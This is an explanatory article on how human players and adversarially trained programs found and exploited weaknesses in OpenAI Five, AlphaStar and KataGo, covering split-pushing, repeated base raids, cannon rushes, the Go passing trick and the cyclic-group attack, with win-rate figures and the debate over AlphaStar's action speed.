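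OpenAI's published win rate of 99.4% counts every abandoned game as a win for the program. People often quit when they were losing, and some quit as soon as both teams had chosen their heroes. Of the program's 7,215 wins, 3,140 were abandoned games. Without them, its win rate is

$$\frac{7{,}215 - 3{,}140}{7{,}257 - 3{,}140} = \frac{4{,}075}{4{,}117} \approx 99.0\%$$

Leaving out all the abandoned games slightly understates how well the program played, because it would have won most of them. The difference between the two win rates is larger than it looks, since 99.4% means one loss in about 173 games and 99.0% means one in 98.

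GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that OpenAI Five first lost after 459 games, six hours and nine minutes into the event. According to ONE Esports, the winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who beat it in 45 minutes. The 115 people who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, which put them in about the top 1% of players.

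One team won ten games in a row. The other 28 winning teams therefore shared at most 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. GamesBeat lists more streaks of two and three games than these totals allow, perhaps because it counted teams differently.

### How one team won ten games in a row

ONE Esports describes the team's strategy as *split-pushing*. Dota 2 has three lanes connecting the two bases, and a team that split-pushes spreads out to attack buildings in different lanes while avoiding fights with the enemy team. Defenders who stay together can stop only one of these attacks at a time.

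The human team killed the program's creeps before they reached the humans' base, which kept the program from ignoring the attackers and destroying that base first. Buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the program's five heroes could reach the base together and still make little progress. Meanwhile, the human players wore down the program's defences elsewhere until they had exposed its ancient. They had bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and the program didn't react fast enough to save the ancient.

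The strategy avoided fights, which were what OpenAI Five did best. Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI* (2019) observes that professional teams tended to build their play around two heroes, with the others in support. OpenAI Five spread its resources more evenly, so any of its heroes could lead an attack for the first 15 to 20 minutes. This was a big advantage in fights but helped much less against opponents who refused to fight.

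The program was probably unprepared for such opponents because the copies of itself that it practised against also relied heavily on group fights. At one stage, the developers noticed that all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight anyone who approached, so they missed out on the resources of the other two lanes. The developers then assigned each hero to certain lanes at random and penalised it for leaving them. A later experiment suggested that this had made little difference.

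The final version of OpenAI Five moved its heroes around the map more than human teams do and could avoid fights when it was behind, but it evidently still had trouble with a team that avoided fights for the whole game. In the Reddit session, a player asked whether the program could learn to set a trap for a split-pushing opponent. A developer replied that it was hard to compare its reasoning with a person's, but that it had learned to counter the strategies that came up in its training. If the copies it played against in training rarely combined split-pushing with killing creeps, it had little chance to learn a defence.

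### Invisibility, blocked paths and pulling

The team that won ten in a row also used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings and get away. OpenAI Five had struggled with invisibility before. OpenAI had excluded it from its matches in June 2018, and PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* noted that the human players at the August benchmark could turn invisible and leave a fight with little resistance.

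Players usually deal with invisible enemies by buying items that reveal them. OpenAI's scripts decided when the program bought wards and other consumable items, so the network couldn't stock up against an invisible hero. The network did choose where to place its wards, but often badly. Viewers saw it put four in the same spot, and the developers suspected that it was only making room for more valuable items.

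Self-play may also have given OpenAI Five the wrong kind of practice. Berner and colleagues mention that people played Riki very differently from OpenAI Five, so games against its own Riki wouldn't have prepared it well for a human player's. Brockman thought it could learn to handle invisibility with more training. Even with this weakness, it could still win against Riki, as it did when OG picked him.

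The program also had trouble with Fissure, an ability of the hero Earthshaker that raises a ridge of rock for a few seconds. At the benchmark, the human team trapped one of the program's heroes behind a Fissure, and the hero stood still instead of trying to escape. The network's inputs included a small map of where each hero could walk, but Berner and colleagues don't say whether it showed temporary obstacles. They say that the program struggled with the ability's geometry and that Earthshaker did worse than other heroes in training. If the program used Fissure badly when playing against copies of itself, it seldom had to escape from a well-placed one.

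OpenAI Five apparently never learned *pulling*. Neutral monsters live in camps beside the lanes. A player can attack a camp at the right moment and lead the monsters into the lane, where the player's own creeps stop to fight them. The opponent in that lane then has fewer creeps to kill and earns less gold and experience. This is different from the creep pulling that beat the 2017 bot.

Galdorf, in *OpenAI bot crushes Dota 2 champions*, quotes Ars Technica as saying that the program never seemed to learn pulling in millions of games against itself. It therefore had no learned response when a human team started pulling.

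Berner and colleagues describe a general problem that probably explains this. Programs that learn by trial and error rarely discover a skill that needs a long and exact series of actions, especially if every failed attempt sets them back. Pulling requires good timing, and a player who gets it wrong loses health and time for nothing. Since October 2018, the network's inputs had included the time until the monsters next appeared. But nadipity said it was unclear whether the program understood the rules of the camps, and even less clear whether it understood their timers.

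OpenAI had solved a similar problem with Roshan, a powerful monster who gives a large reward to the team that kills him. Early versions of the program were too weak to beat Roshan and learned to stay away. The developers then gave him a random amount of health in each training game, so that he was sometimes easy to kill, and the program learned to attack him. For a while it wasted time checking how much health he had left. Berner and colleagues list no similar randomisation to make pulling easier to discover.

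### How hard was it to exploit?

After the Arena, Brockman told reporters that players had worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses, but that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". The results largely support him. In 2017, a player could beat OpenAI's one-on-one bot with the help of two cheap items. Beating OpenAI Five by split-pushing required five people to avoid fights, hold back the creeps and coordinate their attacks for a whole game. Most of the people who beat it were very good players, and few of the winning teams did it twice.

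The 99% win rate overstates how hard the program was to exploit. The average team played only 2.3 games, and people abandoned 43% of all games, so most teams had little time to look for a weakness. Many probably just wanted to play the program that had beaten the champions.

The ten-game streak is better evidence of what a good strategy could do. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the streak is unlikely to have been luck. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, so the team could keep using the same strategy.

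It's less clear how many other teams could have done the same. Players discussed possible exploits on Reddit and Discord during the Arena, but the program still won about 99% of its games. The strategy may have been too difficult for most teams, or three days may have been too short for it to spread. Brockman also said the Arena made OpenAI more confident that it could make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert, but one short event in a restricted version of one game is limited evidence for that.

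In May 2019, OpenAI began training a new version of OpenAI Five, called Rerun, from scratch, using the final rules and network design. After two months, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It had learned through self-play and hadn't trained specifically to beat its predecessor, so it probably won by being better at the game rather than by exploiting a particular weakness. OpenAI had shut down OpenAI Five on 22 April, the day after the Arena closed, and Berner and colleagues report no matches between Rerun and human teams, so it is unknown whether Rerun would have coped any better with split-pushing.

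## How did StarCraft II players beat AlphaStar?

AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professional players in December 2018. A month later, one of them beat a newer version by repeatedly raiding its base, which worked because AlphaStar brought its whole army home every time. Later in 2019, AlphaStar reached the top league of the public ladder, but some strong opponents beat it easily with an unusual early attack.

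### The ten wins in December 2018

DeepMind held the first matches in private and announced the results on 24 January 2019. Dario "TLO" Wünsch lost 5–0 on 12 December 2018. His teammate Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost by the same score a week later, to agents that had trained for longer. All ten games were on one map, and both sides played Protoss, the only race AlphaStar could play at the time.

TLO normally plays Zerg. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) reports that he practised about a hundred games as Protoss and rated himself "not pro level" with it. AlphaStar's win over MaNa is more impressive than its win over TLO because MaNa specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) ranks him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

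AlphaStar had some habits that professionals avoid. According to PCGamesN, in the games against TLO it repeatedly attacked up ramps, left the entrance to its base open early on and built far more workers than usual. TLO couldn't exploit any of these habits to win a game.

DeepMind used a different agent in every game, so the professionals had little chance to study their opponents. The agents had trained against one another in a league, and David Silver, who co-led the project, said DeepMind had picked the "least exploitable set of five". COGconnected's *A Well-Trained AI Took on StarCraft II Pros* reports that TLO was "extremely confident" after watching footage of AlphaStar, but couldn't read an opponent that kept changing its strategy. Switching agents protects a program much as choosing a build at random does, because what a player learns about one agent may not apply to the next. The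 10–0 result therefore doesn't show how any single agent would have done in a second game against the same professional.

### The game that MaNa won

After the broadcast of the December games, MaNa played one more game live, against an agent he hadn't faced before. The agent took an early lead. Its army was mostly Stalkers, which are mobile ground units, and it tended to move them all together. The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* says that AlphaStar had also played this way in the earlier games, and that MaNa noticed.

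When AlphaStar sent its army to attack, MaNa flew a Warp Prism, a transport ship, into its base and dropped two Immortals, heavy ground units that do well against Stalkers. They could do some damage but did not seriously threaten the base. AlphaStar still brought its whole army back. As soon as the army arrived, MaNa picked up his units and flew away. When the army set out again, MaNa came back, and the army turned around again.

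AlphaStar had the bigger army but couldn't use it while marching it back and forth. The raids also slowed its economy, according to Synced. MaNa used the time to build more Immortals. When he had enough to beat the Stalkers, he attacked and won the game.

The Escapist suggests that a human player could have stopped the raids by leaving a few units at home, building fixed defences, or making one or two flying units to shoot down the transport, a Warp Prism. The player could also have ignored the raid and continued the attack. A reader commenting on Korzekwa's article noted that AlphaStar sent three Oracles after the Warp Prism, although Oracles can't shoot at flying units. A single Phoenix, which can shoot at them, would have been enough.

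Bringing the army home was reasonable the first time, when AlphaStar couldn't know that the raiders would leave, but it was a mistake to do it every time. One poster in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* wrote that it had responded "perfectly consistently, which was exactly the problem". AlphaStar's network had a memory that lasted throughout a game, so in principle it could have taken the earlier raids into account, but it evidently hadn't learned to in training. The Brood War bot whose army chased a single Zergling around the map had much the same weakness, although AlphaStar was a far stronger player.

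### Why this agent lost

Two differences may have made the live agent weaker than the December agents. It had to move a camera, as people do, and got full information only about the area on its screen, whereas the earlier agents received details of every visible unit on the map at once. It had also trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss: the agent couldn't cope with the camera, it hadn't trained for long enough, or AlphaStar had always had flaws like this and MaNa had now found one. He thinks the first two mattered most. The agent seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, which makes sense if it couldn't watch both places. It had trained for about as long as the agents that played TLO, and those agents lost 94% of their training games against the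 ones that later beat MaNa.

On DeepMind's internal leaderboard, the version with a camera scored over 7,000, almost as high as a version without one, which suggests that the camera made little difference. But these ratings came from games between AIs, so they couldn't have reflected the weakness if none of the other agents raided a base in this way.

The third explanation is hard to rule out for the same reason. Korzekwa points out that without seeing the training games, it is hard to know whether any agent had learned to harass its opponents as MaNa did, and so whether the December agents would have been vulnerable to the same tactic. The camera could explain why AlphaStar kept its army together, but it explains less well why AlphaStar sent Oracles after a flying transport.

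### Were the December matches fair?

The loss added to an argument about whether AlphaStar had won the earlier games through better decisions or through faster and more precise control. StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), which counts commands such as moving a unit or attacking. AlphaStar averaged 277 APM in the December matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. GamesBeat quotes Silver as saying that AlphaStar used "considerably fewer APMs than a human pro". It reacted in 350 milliseconds on average, which he described as slow for a human player.

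DeepMind also defended AlphaStar's view of the map. Like any player, AlphaStar could see only what its own units could see, and it switched its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much as MaNa and TLO did. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions in overall strategy and in battle, rather than through its speed or view of the map.

Critics replied that an average hides short bursts of speed. Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?* quotes Ars Technica's calculation that DeepMind's limits seemed to allow 50 actions in a single second. Aleksi Pietikäinen, also quoted there, wrote that AlphaStar was winning "specifically because it is demonstrating superhuman execution". On 29 January, DeepMind added a clarification to its announcement, saying that the way TLO used his keyboard had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's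 bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

Korzekwa used the replays to check what the players were doing at their fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's highest five-second rate was 495 actions per minute and MaNa's was 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, while switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, while moving units out of danger, choosing targets and using special abilities.

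Korzekwa also looked at 15 games between professionals. Their fastest five seconds of combat were usually between 200 and 350 APM, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in each of its wins against MaNa. Korzekwa's figures are approximate because he isn't an expert player and had to judge which actions belonged to combat. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that speed had a substantial effect on the results.

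Seeing the whole map probably helped AlphaStar too. It could control units in several places without spending actions on moving a camera, and it did this very effectively against MaNa.

DeepMind's later work partly supports the critics. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the December version played without a limited camera view and could act more often than the final one. They also found that limiting the camera view made AlphaStar weaker. But agents trained with a higher limit on actions per minute performed worse. They suggest that these agents may have spent more of their training perfecting their control of units and less learning different strategies.

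An agent that wins most battles through precise control can win games despite poor decisions elsewhere, so training may do little to correct them. This would fit the way MaNa won. Like the team that split-pushed against OpenAI Five, he avoided the big battles in which AlphaStar was strongest.

### The ladder test of 2019

In July 2019, Blizzard and DeepMind announced that AlphaStar would play on StarCraft II's European ladder against players who had opted in. Most players opted in, and they weren't told when they were facing the AI. AlphaStar could now play all three races, with a separate agent for each. It had to use an in-game camera and could carry out at most 22 different actions in any five seconds.

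TLO, who had advised DeepMind on these limits and co-wrote the paper, said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman, and that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once. Korzekwa, who was independent, looked at replays that players had posted of games they believed were against AlphaStar. In those games, the AI never exceeded 380 actions per minute, and its peaks didn't occur in combat.

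DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of its training. The first version had only learned to imitate human games, and it rated above 84% of players. The final version played 30 games with each race. TLO's average rating over his 200 most recent games was 6,336, so Blizzard's rating model gives AlphaStar the following chances against him:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Predicted win rate against TLO |
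|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

All three ratings put AlphaStar in Grandmaster, the ladder's top league, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 active European players. But it no longer seemed to outclass professionals, as it had in December. Churchill, who reviewed the paper for the journal *Nature*, said in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II* that AlphaStar could beat "low-tier professional human players" but was a long way from the best.

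He also noted that AlphaStar had to train on any new map, while people adapt much faster. Blizzard changed the maps a few weeks before the ladder test began, but DeepMind avoided this problem by having AlphaStar play only on the four maps it had already trained on.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that, because the test was blind, it didn't directly measure how easily opponents could exploit AlphaStar in repeated games. DeepMind ended the second stage of testing early because AlphaStar's anonymity had been compromised. For the final stage, it spread the games over several accounts to make the AI harder to identify. Anonymity made the rating a more reliable measure of ordinary play, but also made it harder for players to find a weakness and use it again.

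### What the replays showed

Players still found ways to recognise AlphaStar. Lowko, a Dutch player who streams his games, became suspicious when an opponent in a lost position flew workers into his base to attack his units. He won, watched the replay and saw that his opponent had never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts skilled players use to select their units. Other players found the same pattern in their own games.

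The suspected AlphaStar accounts won about 90–95% of their games early in the test. But Korzekwa reports that they made mistakes that skilled people almost never make. They trapped themselves in their bases with new buildings, crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks and kept using tactics that weren't working. He saw this as a sign that AlphaStar's agents didn't tend to learn defences against the kind of trick MaNa had used.

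DeepMind later released the replays of AlphaStar's ladder games, so other researchers knew which games to study. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu et al., 2023) reports that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the *cannon rush*. In this attack, a Protoss player secretly sends a worker to the enemy base in the first few minutes and builds Photon Cannons beside it. These towers normally defend a player's own base. A defender who sees them going up can kill the worker or destroy the unfinished cannons. Once several are complete, they are much harder to remove because the defender has few military units that early.

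Defending against a cannon rush therefore depends on finding it early. Huang and colleagues say that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and didn't know what its opponents were doing. They work for Tencent and were presenting a rival program, ROA-Star, so they had a reason to stress AlphaStar's faults, but anyone can check their claim against the replays.

The number of games AlphaStar lost to cannon rushes is not reported, but its listed record against non-professionals in games between two Protoss players is 11 wins and 3 losses. If this record covers the final ladder test, at most three of its losses in that test came from cannon rushes against its Protoss agent. The replays show that the weakness existed, but there are too few games to tell how reliably a player could have exploited it.

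The losses are surprising because AlphaStar had faced cannon rushes before. According to Blizzard Entertainment's *Watch the DeepMind - StarCraft II Demonstration VoD*, an earlier version could defend against them in November 2018. Agents in DeepMind's first league often used cannon rushes early in training, then abandoned them for other strategies. DeepMind also tested the final version against 17 agents it had trained to follow particular strategies, including a cannon rush, and AlphaStar did better against the group as training went on.

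However, doing better against the group doesn't show that AlphaStar could stop every cannon rush. A person may place the cannons somewhere else, build them at a different time or react differently when the defender attacks the worker. If AlphaStar had learned to stop only the versions that other agents used, it could still lose to a person's version.

### How a player finds a weakness

MaNa found his trick during the game. He raided with only a transport and two units, and AlphaStar brought back its whole army. He repeated the raid to see whether AlphaStar would react the same way. When it did, he could plan on keeping its army away from his base for as long as he needed while risking only a few units.

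A professional opponent would soon have left some units behind. After his defeat in December, MaNa said he had realised how much his play relied on "forcing mistakes" and exploiting human reactions. AlphaStar didn't react like a person, so some of his usual methods may have worked less well against it. But it also reacted more predictably, and he took advantage of that in January.

The cannon rushes didn't require this kind of search. A player who liked the strategy could use it on the ladder and win without knowing that the opponent was an AI. But to exploit the weakness again, the player would have had to realise afterwards that the opponent was AlphaStar and then be matched with it a second time by chance. The final version played only 90 games.

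Huang and colleagues later gave three professionals a better opportunity to find an AI's weaknesses. Each played 20 games against ROA-Star and could try different approaches. ROA-Star had the advantage over all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played.

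## How did people beat Go programs that are stronger than any professional?

Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it learned to capture large groups of stones that KataGo could easily have saved. A strong amateur learned the method from the program's games and used it himself, and other players have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way. The people who beat OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had found their tricks themselves. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had practised with it, but the researchers know of nobody who exploited this weakness before their program found it.

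### Training a program to beat one opponent

An adversary trains only to beat one victim, which has stopped learning. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tried this with pairs of simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). The victims had learned by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, against random earlier versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as long. It could observe what its victim did but had no access to the victim's network, and it received a reward only at the end of each game.

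In one of the games, a humanoid robot tries to run past another to a finish line. The ordinary blocker, which had trained alongside the runner, stopped it in 47% of games. The adversary stopped it in 86%. It dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary from the runner by replacing the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary. Against the ordinary blocker, the runner did worse without this information, losing 78% of games instead of 47%. So the adversary won because of how the runner reacted to seeing it. A blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough.

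The method worked less well in other games. In sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two other victims. Adversaries also did badly when the wrestlers were four-legged robots. None of the victims was especially good at its game, so the experiment couldn't show whether a superhuman program would have similar weaknesses.

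### The first attack on a strong Go program

Timbers and colleagues tried a similar method on a copy of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by self-play. They call the attacker's strategy an *approximate best response*, because training finds a good reply to the frozen program but can't guarantee the best one. The attacker trained much as AlphaZero does, except that when it looked ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's moves.

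The attacker won 90% of games against the victim's network alone and 65% when the victim examined 800 positions before each move. Wang and colleagues, who report these figures, estimate that with that much search the victim played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. The attacker took much longer to find a winning strategy when the victim searched more.

However, the attacker's wins depended on how the computer scored the games. The attacker avoided passing until the board was almost full. When both players then passed, the computer left dead stones on the board and scored the game as a win for the attacker. Timbers and colleagues acknowledge that human players would have removed those stones and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero.

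In chess, the attacker beat an early version of the victim, but failed once the victim had trained for twice as long. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it had no wins against the better versions to learn from. Wang and colleagues had to solve the same problem to attack KataGo.

### How the adversary learned to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. They gave the adversary what they call gray-box access. It could run KataGo's network on any position and get the output, but it couldn't read the weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. Anyone who can run a copy of a program could attack it this way. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

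The adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, a method Wang and colleagues call *victim-play*. It learned only from its own turns, because training on KataGo's turns too would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Its network was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about a fiftieth of the computation per position.

The network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to a fully trained KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early version of KataGo, which they could do because KataGo's developers had published networks from throughout its training. Once the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. For the more successful of their two attacks, they then increased the final version's search from 2 visits per move up to 131,072, raising it each time the adversary won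 75% of its games.

The adversary also needed its own way of looking ahead. KataGo uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which examines possible continuations one position at a time. Each time, the search starts from the current position and follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that it hasn't examined yet. When it is KataGo's turn in position *x*, the search follows the move to the position *c* with the highest score:

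$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\,\hat{\pi}(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

*V̄*(*c*) is the average of the network's estimates of the result over *c* and the later positions the search has reached through it. *π̂*(*c*) is the probability the network gives to the move, and *S* is the number of positions the search has examined from a given point onwards. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried, like the one in the UCB-1 formula for choosing openings, and the constant *α* sets its size. On the opponent's turn, the search reverses the rule and follows the moves that look worst for KataGo. This amounts to assuming that the opponent judges positions the same way KataGo does.

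An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will reply well, which doesn't suit an adversary. Suppose a move sets a trap that wins unless KataGo finds the one good reply. An ordinary search will concentrate on that reply and reject the move. The adversary's search instead picks KataGo's reply at random, using the probabilities that KataGo's own network gives to each one. If the network gives the good reply a 5% chance, the trap works in about 95% of the paths that the search follows, so the adversary plays the move.

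This model is perfect when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo searches. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search on every KataGo turn. That multiplies the computation required by the number of visits KataGo uses, so Wang and colleagues used it only for smaller tests.

### The passing trick

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

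The adversary secured one corner of the board and scattered stones over the rest, where KataGo could have captured them. KataGo passed before doing so, as if it had already won. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules in use, an empty area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones that might still survive. The adversary got points for its corner, but its stray stones stopped KataGo from scoring much of its own territory.

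In 250 games examined by Wang and colleagues, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points. It won only three of these games, the three in which it didn't pass. An earlier KataGo network was even easier to beat. Without search, it lost every game to a program that played random legal moves and passed when this would win.

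A little search protected KataGo from the adversary. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% when the adversary used the more accurate model of KataGo's replies. At 32 visits, the adversary could no longer win.

Wang and colleagues also stopped the trick with a hand-written rule, which let KataGo pass only when it had no useful move left outside territory that was already completely safe. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But the rule also forbade passing in some positions where passing may be correct, because whoever moves first in a particular area could have stones captured there. In another experiment, an adversary learned to set up such positions and beat the protected version.

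### Was it only a matter of scoring rules?

Some people objected that KataGo had passed sensibly and lost on a technicality. A human player might well have passed in the same position. In a game between people, both players would then have agreed that the stray stones were dead, and KataGo would have won.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained to play by. Its training games used a variety of rules, and its network received the current rules as part of its input. No rules were more common in training than the ones used in these matches. Wang and colleagues had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass earlier when playing people. KataGo could also have won by continuing to play, as the version with the hand-written rule did every time.

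The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake, but the objection still limits what we can conclude from the passing trick about its skill at Go. Someone playing KataGo under human rules couldn't win this way, and the trick stops working once the program looks ahead even slightly. The second attack avoids the objection because the adversary captures KataGo's stones.

### The cyclic attack

In Go, stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the board's lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A group usually becomes permanently safe by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

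A *cyclic group* is a group of stones that forms a closed ring, usually around some enemy stones. It needs liberties or eyes like any other group, but KataGo greatly overestimated how safe such rings were. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network counted the same liberties more than once as it went around the ring. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so the adversary had to make KataGo build one.

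Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, analysed a typical game. The adversary played poor moves from the start, and by move 9, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%, according to *Game analysis* on the team's website. On move 20, the adversary began to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards, this group was dead. The adversary played its other stones mostly near the edges, which left KataGo in control of the centre.

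KataGo's stones formed a ring around the small group. At move 74, the adversary began to surround the ring, which took more than 100 moves. During this time, KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move. Pelrine thought even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere, and after the adversary played move 189, the ring could no longer escape.

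During most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, far too late to save the group. In some games, it swung up and down several times first. The adversary's estimate changed more gradually and was less confident. KataGo's confidence helps explain why it didn't defend, since a player who is almost certain of winning and sees no danger has no reason to use a move to protect a group.

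Wang and colleagues had trained this adversary against KataGo with the hand-written passing rule. It also beat KataGo without the rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% |

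The adversary used only 600 visits per move in these games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, so 4,096 visits is far more than it needs to beat the best professionals. The 72% result comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 83%.

The adversary won and lost individual games by large margins. *Cyclic attack*, another page of the team's website, has sample games against an opponent using ten million visits. The adversary's wins there were by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and its two losses were by 127.5 and 282.5. It gave up most of the board to build its trap, so if it failed to capture the ring, it usually had little left.

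Training the final adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Much of that computation went to running KataGo's deep searches near the end of the adversary's training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the protected version with 4,096 visits. Finding this weakness took much more computation than finding the passing trick, but less than training another KataGo would.

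### How much did more search help?

The table shows that searching more made KataGo harder to beat. Pelrine also selected ten positions from games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to an earlier adversary. In each, KataGo still had a winning move but hadn't played it. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

The adversary partly made up for this by setting traps further in advance. In 25 wins against KataGo with relatively little search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the danger.

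Searching more also quickly becomes impractical. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Amateurs can beat the adversary

The adversary had beaten a superhuman program, but it was a poor Go player. A novice on the research team played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then let the public play it on KGS, an online Go server. Over more than 2,300 games, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's rank.

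The adversary played somewhat below its strength in these games, because it was still using KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

Amateurs therefore beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any amateur who plays in the normal way. The pattern is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues had not simply trained a better Go player with less compute, because a better player would have beaten the amateurs too.

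### How human players used the attack

Pelrine, an amateur ranked 6 dan, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help during play. The online explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares his rank to that of an international master in chess, a very strong player but well short of the best professionals.

Pelrine first built a small group inside the program's territory, with barely enough room to survive, and let the program surround it with a ring of stones. He then loosely surrounded the ring. The explainer advises players to start filling the ring's liberties even if a normal count suggests they will lose the race, because the program will often play elsewhere instead of defending. Pelrine also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win him the game.

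On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available on the server at the time. He then let it start with three, five and finally nine extra stones, and won each time. With nine extra stones, a professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent, human or computer. In the nine-stone game, his ring around KataGo's stones had several gaps, and KataGo could have captured some of the surrounding stones or made its group safe. It did neither and resigned after move 227.

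*Human games* reports that Pelrine also beat a newer KataGo network, which Wu had trained for a tournament, at 100,000 visits per move. He beat another program, Leela Zero, at the same number of visits, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits.

Pelrine's results alone don't show whether ordinary players could do this. In a February 2023 forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, one poster says that a 5-kyu player, a mid-level amateur, had reported succeeding two months earlier. That is a second-hand account of one success, but other players have reproduced the attack more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues list human wins against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Someone on the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have repeated the nine-stone wins against several versions of KataGo.

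Readers of the explainer argued about whether a human had really beaten the AI. One objected that the strategy came from a computer search that took a substantial fraction of the computation used to train KataGo. The explainer's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. Pelrine made all his own decisions during the games, so it seems fair to call them human wins. But they show only that people can use this weakness once they know about it. KataGo's long public record suggests that the weakness was much harder to find than to use.

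### What transfer between programs shows

The adversary itself did much worse against other programs. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues expect both programs to be superhuman at the settings used.

Even these win rates are high for an adversary that loses to novices. In a comment on the explainer, co-author Tony Wang calculated that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would normally have a rating in the top 250. The adversary won its games with the cyclic attack, so its wins weren't just luck.

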